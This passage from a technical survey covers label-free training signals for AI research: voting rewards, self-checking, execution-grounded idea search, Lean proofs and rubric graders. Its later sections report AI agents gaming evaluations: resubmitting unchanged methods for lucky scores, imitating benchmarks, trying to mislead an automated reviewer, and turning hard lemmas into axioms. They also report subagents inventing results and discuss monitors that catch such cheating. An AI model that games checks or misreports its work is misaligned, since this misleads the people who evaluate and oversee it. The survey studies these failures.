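where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, 88% and then 95%. Real training steps cover only part of this distance, but they move in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, and nothing in the formula depends on whether it is correct.

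He and colleagues observed this by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### What long training does to the vote

Majority voting can still produce large gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, which attempted each problem 32 times. They used three training sets and tested the model on competition problems outside them. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. At its best, it solved roughly twice as many test problems as before training.

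The remaining set, called DAPO, has about 17,400 problems and is harder. Test accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. Its reward had jumped because all its attempts now agreed.

No behaviour can earn more reward than always answering 1. A model that solves every problem in 70% of its attempts earns an average of 0.7, while a model that always answers 1 earns a full point on every attempt, even on problems it cannot solve. Training is also unlikely to undo this behaviour, because once all 32 attempts agree, every advantage based on the vote is zero. Only a very weak penalty for drifting from the original model still pushed against it.

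Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse because it is easier for a model to learn to agree with itself than to learn to solve them. A larger 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on an easier set.

They tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small answer key was enough. It still has to exist.
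- **Fixing the labels in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and these labels never changed. Always answering 1 then stops paying, because the label no longer follows the model. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy, but every problem on which the original model voted wrongly kept its wrong label.
- **Training on easy problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it performed about as well as one trained with true answers on all of DAPO.

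The success with easy problems may not last. The reward quickly settled around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers say a collapse could still occur with longer training.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the decline. They tried five rewards based on votes or confidence and varied the batch size, the number of attempts, the sampling temperature and the drift penalty. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Very small training sets were safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single exam, the model settled on one answer to each problem and its accuracy stayed high.

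Higher test accuracy does not show that the labels were correct. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was usually wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Random-reward controls therefore matter (see the section on how to tell whether a filter has worked).

### Learning from the whole solution

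A reward of 0 or 1 uses very little of what a vote produces. The vote also picks out complete solutions, and a model can learn from these in more detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, do this as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. If at least half end in the same answer, one of these becomes the reference solution.
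2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the problem and the reference solution.
3. The teacher goes through a solution that ended in a different answer and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. The model in training, which sees only the problem, moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The method skips problems without a majority, and also those on which all attempts agree, since there is nothing to correct.

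Li and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using five sets of competition problems. With extended reasoning turned off, the eight-billion-parameter model improved from 43.6% to 54.3%. It reached 52.0% when the same procedure used true solutions as references, and 45.4% with GRPO and true answers. A plain majority-vote reward left it at 43.5%. With extended reasoning turned on, the model started at 76.1% and reached 78.0% with either voted or true references.

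It is too early to conclude that voted solutions are better than true ones. Li and colleagues tested up to six versions of the model from each distillation run and reported the best test score, and they had not yet repeated the runs to measure random variation. The setting they describe as the default scored 54.3% in the main comparison and 57.1% in a later one. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the setting's lead over the true solutions.

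In follow-up tests on a sample of 64 training problems, 94% had a clear enough majority to produce a label, and 87% of those labels were correct. But when the teacher was given only the voted answer, without the reasoning, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, so the gain depended on having a full solution to compare against.

A stricter vote did not help either. Scores were 58.6% when 30% of attempts had to agree and 44.4% when 90% did. The second score is low because, with eight attempts, a 90% threshold requires all eight to agree, and the method skips problems where they all do. The model presumably learned almost nothing. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) also builds its references from unlabelled attempts, and focuses on making training robust to errors in those references.

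### Rewarding confidence

Confidence needs only one attempt and no final answer, so a developer could in principle apply it to any text. At each token, the model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is zero when the model is certain and high when many tokens seem about equally likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training with low entropy as the only reward and reports better reasoning without any outside supervision. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a related score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely.

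A model can increase these rewards without improving its answers. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35, whereas a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Rewarding the total probability therefore favours short answers. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this bias but favours answers padded with predictable text. If a model follows its 100-token answer with 900 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises from −0.105 to −0.011, where 0 would be complete certainty.

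He et al. saw both failures. Rewarding total probability led to overly brief answers, while rewards based on average entropy led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* likewise reports that self-certainty kept improving accuracy in tests where models quickly exploited simpler confidence scores.

Results were similar in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), entropy rewards made some models' responses very short and pushed others to the maximum length. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept responses from growing to the maximum length, but some narrowing remained. Even without a collapse, the benefit can be small. In Li and colleagues' tests with reasoning turned off, rewards for low entropy or self-certainty improved average scores by at most 1.5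 percentage points.

### Checking each solution many times

A model can also judge its own solutions directly, and the developer can look for agreement among the judgements. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took this approach. They started with questions in mathematics, science and programming and removed the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then put every solution through three checks:

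- **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution, reconstructs the question from it, and compares this with the original question. A mismatch suggests that the solution answers something else.
- **Factuality.** The model looks for errors of fact and logic.
- **Correctness.** The model decides whether the solution is correct.

The model repeated each check five times and rejected a solution if any judgement was unfavourable. It then trained on the solutions that passed. The next table shows the gains in percentage points, each averaged over two test sets.

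| Size of Qwen3 model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| 4 billion | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| 8 billion | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points reported in the abstract for the middle model are sums over the two test sets. The science results are the least convincing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions used as one of the science tests, the smallest model scored 12.3% before training and the largest 8.7%, so differences of a point or two there probably mean little.

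Lee and Liang also varied the filter. In programming, training on filtered solutions improved the model, but training on unfiltered ones made it worse than before. In mathematics, filtering solutions by asking five times whether each was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks. Stricter checking helped only when the model wrote enough solutions, because with few candidates it left too little to train on.

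Another comparison applied the same checks at test time, without any training. This took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model needed only one call and scored higher in five of six comparisons, so training had given it most of the benefit of checking.

Requiring unanimity works well against mistakes that the model sometimes notices. Suppose each of the 15 judgements independently accepts a correct solution 98% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. A correct solution then has a 74% chance of passing all 15, and a wrong one has a 3.5% chance. Requiring unanimity therefore raises $\phi/\psi$ from about 1.2 for a single judgement to 21.

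But suppose one wrong solution in ten contains an error the model never detects, so that it passes as often as a correct solution. The ratio drops to 7. More repetitions can raise it to at most 10, because they filter out only the wrong solutions whose errors the model can detect. Lee and Liang acknowledge that training on self-checked solutions can reinforce systematic mistakes.

### Asking different models

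Models with different weaknesses might catch errors that one model would always miss. Economists have studied the similar problem of scoring people's reports when nobody can check the truth. Their method, peer prediction, scores each report by how well it predicts other people's reports. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

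The models answer a question in random order, and each one sees the answers before its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the group's answer. For each earlier answer $y_i$, the method calculates how much it helps the model that wrote it to predict the group's answer to question $x$:

$$r_i = \log p(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p(y_N \mid x)$$

Each model then trains on its own answer with a weight of $1/(1+e^{r_i/3})$. The weight is 0.27 for an answer that strongly predicts the group's ($r_i = 3$) and 0.73 for one that points away from it ($r_i = -3$). Feng, Zhang and colleagues explain that a model already in line with the group has less to correct. But the formula is puzzling. Training a model on its own answer normally makes that answer more likely, so the formula as written appears to reinforce most strongly the answers that fit the group least.

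Accuracy nevertheless rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from peer prediction, because the models trained on the test questions, without the answers, while the comparison models trained on 500 problems from elsewhere. Feng, Zhang and colleagues leave tests on new questions to future work.

Their measurements before training offer better support for using different models. They had each model choose among several solutions that it or another model had written. For most generators, the best chooser was a different model. After training, the largest gains from this selection had shrunk by 26% to 40%, which suggests that the generators had learned some of what the best chooser could add.

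### From mathematics to research

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, with some from science questions and programming. The researchers did not use the answer keys in the training signal, but they did use them to measure progress, choose the best version of a model and notice when it collapsed. A developer who trained on research papers would have no answer key. The agreement score would rise in both good and bad runs, and the developer would have no simple way to tell them apart.

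Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. If a model writes eight papers about why the method from the earlier example saves 15% of training steps, no two papers will match. A method from He and colleagues groups answers by meaning and rewards those in large groups. It could sort the papers by conclusion, but if many gave garbled text as the explanation, it would reward all of them, including those whose experiments do not support the claim. Repeated self-checking avoids this problem because it judges one paper at a time. Of the three checks, though, cycle consistency would mostly show that the paper is about the right question, and the other two would depend on what the model can recognise from the text. Written criteria may help the judge, as the section on rubrics and model graders discusses.

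A greater concern is that a new and correct claim may be a minority view. Suppose 24 of 32 papers attribute the saving to garbled text, six give various other explanations, and two correctly show that smaller steps alone would have the same effect. A majority-vote reward gives these two papers zero, which under GRPO becomes an advantage of −1.73 for each. Self-distillation would go further by taking a conventional paper as the reference and revising the correct ones towards it. Training only on questions with strong agreement would make this less common, but would leave out the open questions for which research is most useful.

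Shared errors make this worse. Samples from one model all reflect the same training data, so 100 agreeing papers may contain little more evidence than one. The previous section showed that a generator converges to its filter's beliefs, and when the filter is the model's agreement with itself, those beliefs are the model's own. Comparing different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same scientific literature may well share its misconceptions.

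Some questions about a paper do have short answers. A developer can ask a model 20 times to recalculate the 15% saving from the recorded results, or to state how many runs each method received, and a program can compare the answers. If they differ, the developer knows which part of the paper an expert should spend half an hour checking.

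## What do running the code and formal proof establish?

Running an experiment adds outside information, which a model doesn't get by voting on its own answers or rechecking its own text. The result depends on the data and the computers, regardless of what the model predicted. A formal proof provides a similar outside check for mathematics, because a program can verify every step. These two proxies come closest to a ground-truth checker, but each tests something narrower than whether a paper is right.

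### Ideas before and after the experiment

Experts can badly misjudge an idea that nobody has tried. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model higher than ideas from researchers on novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both groups. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea within topics they had chosen. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19, but the participants did not know which kind they had received. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, which kept the projects feasible.

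The participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares average scores on a ten-point scale before and after execution.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
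|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but that difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once. It was significant on some measures only when the researchers treated every review as a separate data point, and four or five reviews of the same project are hardly independent. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

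Reviewers who saw only the idea had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed missing baselines, doubtful metrics and high computing costs. Some of the drop may come from changes the participants made. In six of the model's projects, for example, they used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human judges. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion.

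A filter that graded ideas from their descriptions would have favoured the model's ideas by more than a point on effectiveness, but that advantage disappeared after execution. Scores before execution generally predicted later scores only weakly. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Newer models may well write better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers would still find it hard to predict the results.

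Paying people to find out cost about $2,700 per idea at the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, before computing and review. The 43 ideas together cost about $115,000, and a single step of GRPO can need more than 43 scores.

### An automatic laboratory

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) handed the execution to machines. Their system takes a batch of ideas in plain language and returns a score for each. It has three parts:

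- **Implementer.** A language model receives the idea and a working baseline program, and writes ten versions of the code changes. If a version does not fit into the program, the model sees the error and can revise its changes up to twice. The implementer passes on the first version that fits.
- **Scheduler.** This program collects the modified code, works out what hardware each experiment needs and starts the experiment when that hardware is free.
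- **Worker.** A cluster of GPUs, the processors on which developers train models, runs the experiment and records the result. If the code crashes, the worker stops.

The code only has to fit into the baseline program before it runs, so nothing at this stage ensures that it does what the idea describes.

The researchers built two environments, each with its own baseline, data and score. In the pre-training environment, the goal is to find faster ways to train a language model of 124 million parameters from scratch. This task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed prediction error in the least time on eight GPUs. To keep the experiments equally long, the researchers gave each idea 25 minutes and used $1/\text{loss}$ as the reward, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. In the post-training environment, the goal is to improve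 GRPO itself. Each idea gets a fixed amount of time to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward is the model's highest accuracy on a set of validation problems.

Models at the time could run most of their own ideas. At least 90% of the pre-training ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus produced a result. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet's post-training ideas ran 84% of the time when it implemented them itself and 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. A score from this system therefore reflects the implementer's skill as well as the quality of the idea.

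Si, Yang and colleagues first used the system for evolutionary search, which improves the ideas without changing the model that writes them. The model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, the system tests them, and the results go into the prompt for the next batch. Some of the new ideas must combine earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the rest must differ from what the model has seen. Ten rounds produced the following results.

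| | Baseline | Best idea from search | Best human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on validation problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human entry for post-training is from students on a Stanford course who had the same assignment, and the one for pre-training is the speedrun record as of December 2025. In post-training, the 0.6-point lead over the best student means little. The 69.4% is the best result from hundreds of ideas, each scored at its best point during training, so some of that score is probably luck, but luck could hardly explain the 21-point gain over the baseline. In pre-training, the search cut the time by 45%, but the human record was still more than nine times faster.

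With feedback from the experiments, GPT-5 found better pre-training ideas in three rounds of search than it did by writing the same number of ideas without feedback. But only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving in later rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found its winning post-training idea in the second round, mostly by simplifying GRPO and tuning its settings, and then levelled off.

### Why training on the results narrowed the ideas

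The researchers then used the execution score to train a generator with GRPO, starting from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each round had 256 ideas in the post-training environment and 128 in the pre-training one. Each pre-training idea ran on eight GPUs, so a round occupied 1,024 GPUs. Although these experiments were on a very small model, 68 rounds of 25 minutes come to as much as 29,000 GPU-hours.

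In post-training, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round got no better. In pre-training, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246, again with no clear trend in the best idea. The pre-training ideas also became nearly uniform. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard type of normalisation layer with another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 of the 128 did. A higher average matters less in research than in mathematics tutoring, because one excellent research idea can be worth more than a hundred safe ones.

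The treatment of failed runs explains much of this. If an idea's code crashed, its reward was zero, so the average reward for a kind of idea is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = P(\text{the code runs}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{the code runs}]$$

In the pre-training environment, the unchanged baseline has a loss of 3.255 and would earn a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141 and a reward of 0.318. That improvement raises the reward by only 0.011, whereas a crash lowers it by about 0.3. An idea that good would earn a higher average reward than a trivial change only if its code ran at least 96% as often.

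GRPO's advantages show the same imbalance. Suppose a fifth of the ideas in a group crash and nearly all the others match the baseline. A crash then gets an advantage of −2.0, an ordinary idea gets +0.50, and the best idea from the search would get +0.59. Training would strongly discourage ideas likely to crash but barely favor the best idea over one that only matched the baseline.

Ambitious ideas need more complicated code, which is more likely to crash. Si, Yang and colleagues found that ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. They also found that the generator's reasoning became much shorter during training, and suspect it was learning to avoid complexity.

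Even the average idea may not have improved. Both final averages are below the unchanged baseline's reward, which is 0.307 in pre-training and 0.480 in post-training. If every working pre-training idea had only matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would account for the whole rise in reward. The generator may mostly have learned to propose ideas that the implementer could code.

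Si, Yang and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment. They showed the generator earlier ideas and results, rewarded longer outputs, and penalised similarity to the previous round's ideas. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking and the similarity penalty kept the ideas varied, but neither clearly improved the results, and the researchers ended these runs early. None of the remedies removed the penalty for crashing.

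A developer could instead leave crashed runs out of the group, so that GRPO compares only ideas that produced a result, but then training would no longer discourage ideas too vague to implement. The developer could also allow several attempts at the code for each idea. If each attempt works half the time, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. The real rate would be lower, because some of the ideas needed software that the environment did not support and would fail on every attempt.

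### What a good number can hide

Suppose somebody runs the code behind the paper about garbled training text and finds a 15% saving. This establishes that the program produced that number, but the paper could still be wrong in many ways.

A program that runs without error and scores well may have had access to the answers. While Si, Yang and colleagues were developing the pre-training environment, several modified programs let the model see the text it was supposed to predict. Such a program gets an excellent score, but the score is not evidence that the model predicts well. In response, the researchers froze the evaluation settings and revealed the text one token at a time. In the post-training environment, they kept the evaluation code in a file that the implementer could not change.

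The result may also be partly luck. Training starts from random numbers, determined by a seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different score. This matters most when an automated researcher can try many times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done with Anthropic, describes teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best result for each kind of misbehaviour was the highest of roughly 150 scores, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation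 of two points, the highest score would still be about five points above the average.

Some agents took advantage of this. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this resubmission "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods before training. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

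The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor used the same model as the agents. The researchers also did not train the agents on their scores. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation or hide its failed runs. Training on the highest scores could produce such an agent, for the reasons given in the section on imperfect filters.

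Cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2026 that cheating affected its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR did not consider the resulting figures robust. A model looks more capable if successful cheats count as successes than if they count as failures. The designer of a training filter has to make the same choice, and counting cheats as successes there also teaches the model to cheat again.

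Chen and colleagues made overfitting to one test harder by scoring each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results across the benchmarks, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. The highest-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

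A gain may also disappear in larger models. Si, Yang and colleagues did not test their winning ideas beyond the small models and datasets used in the search. Chen and colleagues applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers would often want to extrapolate to much larger models.

How good a result looks also depends on what it is compared with. The 19.7-minute result from evolutionary search looks impressive against a baseline of 35.9 minutes, but not against the human record of 2.1. Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they compared their agents with 28 safety researchers. The agents' best method won on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours to write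 an idea and no chance to improve it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Even a real gain against a fair baseline can come with a false explanation. One of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas in the post-training environment was to give correct solutions a slightly higher reward if they contained more reasoning steps. The idea's code scored 65.6%, far above the baseline, but it also switched to the simpler form of GRPO and the learning rate that the search had already found to work well. Those settings probably account for most of the gain, and the extra reward may have added nothing or done harm. If a filter selected the idea for its score, the generator would also learn the unsupported explanation.

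To separate the causes, somebody would have to test the new settings and the extra reward, each without the other. As an easier precaution, Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method and the reasons for it before seeing any results, and a second monitor checked the description against the code. This makes it harder for an agent to invent an explanation afterwards or to describe one method and run another, but it cannot show that an explanation written in advance is correct.

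### Working code, poor research

An automated researcher can run everything properly, report it honestly and still produce bad research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to a machine-learning conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built for. The researchers gave each question to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. The papers' original authors then graded the results on a six-point scale.

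The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. The main agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In the project on personas, for example, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim.

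The authors nevertheless gave the papers scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. A filter that accepted any paper with working code, reproducible numbers and honest reporting would presumably have accepted both.

The agents mostly went wrong in choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model were useless for the task. The original author who graded it called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

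An agent can run an experiment correctly and report the result truthfully, but still learn little if the test is weak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an effect exists, and the experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that the effect exists falls only to 42%. If the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the same negative result would lower the probability to about 10%.

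Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with a different model and different software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This time the agent found a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were again too small and its paper again made no original contribution. The study still covers only two research questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that this could have influenced the design.

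### What a proof checker checks

A mathematical proof avoids many of these problems because its validity does not depend on seeds, datasets or model size. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in complete detail. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type. Persuasive writing does not affect the result, and Lean almost never accepts an invalid derivation.

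However, a file can pass this check without containing a full proof. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The writer can leave a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without proof, or can declare the statement as an axiom. Lean will report both on request. The statement can also be trivial, and Lean cannot detect that the author meant something else.

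For example, a paper might claim that a training method always converges when its steps are small enough. If the formal version mistakenly requires the step size to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2, no step size qualifies. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the method converges for every qualifying step size, but the proof is no evidence that the method converges at any step size.

Formal proof is also limited to what follows from the assumptions. Somebody could prove that, in a simplified model of training, learning is faster if steps are smaller when two halves of a batch disagree. It would take experiments to find out whether garbled documents affect real training the way the simplified model assumes, and whether the saving is 15%.

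### Three levels of checking

Tan and Syrgkanis built CausalSmith, a system that proposes and proves theorems in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. They assess three questions separately rather than combining them into a single score. Lean checks whether the proof is valid, language models check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and people judge whether the result matters.

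The system first develops a result in ordinary mathematical language and breaks it into a graph of typically about a hundred definitions, assumptions, lemmas and theorems. It then writes a formal version of each and proves those that need proof, using a library of 8,179 definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

The second level exists because of failures in CausalSmith's own runs. In one, an agent turned the difficult lemmas into axioms. In another, a model altered an assumption, which made the formal theorem weaker than the one in the paper. Lean accepted the code in both cases. CausalSmith now rejects any finished file that contains a placeholder or declares an axiom, and several agents compare every formal statement with its plain-language version. Two models then independently recheck the whole graph.

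Tan and Syrgkanis write that this audit "guarantees" a match, which seems too strong. They acknowledge elsewhere that the audit is itself a task for language models and that they have not measured how often it fails. With Lean, an undetected mismatch can do harm only in the main theorem and in the definitions and assumptions it relies on. A badly worded lemma cannot make the main theorem invalid, because Lean has checked the entire chain of reasoning. Suppose there are 20 of these definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements in total, each has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the audit catches 90% of the errors. About 4% of the accepted theorems would then contain an undetected mismatch.

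A precision of 96% would be very good for research. But training a generator on the accepted theorems could lower that precision, since a subtly weakened theorem is often easier to prove. CausalSmith adds proven lemmas to its library and keeps a record of past runs but does not retrain its models on its results, so this risk is untested.

People judge importance, the third level, only after the system has made its own selection. Of 144 recorded runs, CausalSmith accepted 14. It downgraded 59 that were sound but not novel enough, and 71 failed because of the proposal or the mathematics. Language models judged novelty, and Tan and Syrgkanis have no independent human ratings to compare those judgements with. People can read and rate the finished papers on a public website.

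The system accepted 14 of its 44 attempts to fill a specific gap in existing theory, such as a missing bound or an exact rate. It accepted none of its 100 attempts at other kinds of question, which included relaxing an assumption, comparing methods and exploring a new setting. Tan and Syrgkanis assigned these categories after the runs had finished, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. But a generator trained on these acceptances would probably learn to propose little besides gap-filling, much as the generator trained on execution scores settled on two simple changes.

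The strongest accepted result concerns estimating the average effect of a treatment from $n$ observations when people fall into $d$ categories. Other researchers had shown that no method could achieve an error below a certain rate, but their own methods fell slightly short of it. CausalSmith constructed an estimator whose mean squared error shrinks at that rate:

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{d}{n\log n}\right)^2$$

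Lean verified that the estimator achieves this, but not that no other method can do better, because the formal theorem assumes the earlier bound. CausalSmith states this assumption in the Lean code, so a reader can see which half of the claim depends on the published literature rather than a formal proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The distinction between formal and informal proofs matters more as models write more mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

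By the following day, outside mathematicians had had little time to confirm or correct any of them. If each manuscript took one working day to check, one mathematician would need about three years to check them all, and a hard proof can take far longer than a day. Where there is a Lean proof, the mathematician can skip the derivation and check that the definitions, assumptions and final statement match the manuscript's. A developer training on the collection could begin with those manuscripts, but would still need a way to decide which theorems are worth learning from.

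## Can rubrics and model graders judge research?

Checking that code works and proofs are valid doesn't show whether an experiment tests the right thing or a theorem is worth having. Somebody has to read the work to judge that, and experts can't read the thousands of drafts a training run produces, so developers use a language model as a grader. If they ask it for a mark out of ten, the mark changes with the wording of the request and tends to favour long or fluent text. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. It lists the requirements a good output should meet, and the grader decides which of them the output meets.

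### From requirements to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with GRPO and used the weighted share of requirements met as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds that output $y$ meets requirement $j$ of the rubric for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for essential requirements, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A ground-truth checker is the special case in which the only requirement is a correct answer.

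The table below applies these weights to two invented plans for the experiment on garbled training text.

| Requirement | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the method with a well-tuned baseline | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats every run with several seeds | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Tests whether smaller steps alone give the same saving | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids choosing settings on the test data | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
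| States the computing cost | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **0.74** |

A weighted average lets a plan make up for a fatal omission by meeting easier requirements. Plan A wins even though it could never show that garbled text explains the saving, and making the test of smaller steps essential would only produce a tie at 0.76.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, and this method gave the best results overall. It lets the grader let one omission decide the mark, but the developer can no longer see how much each requirement counted.

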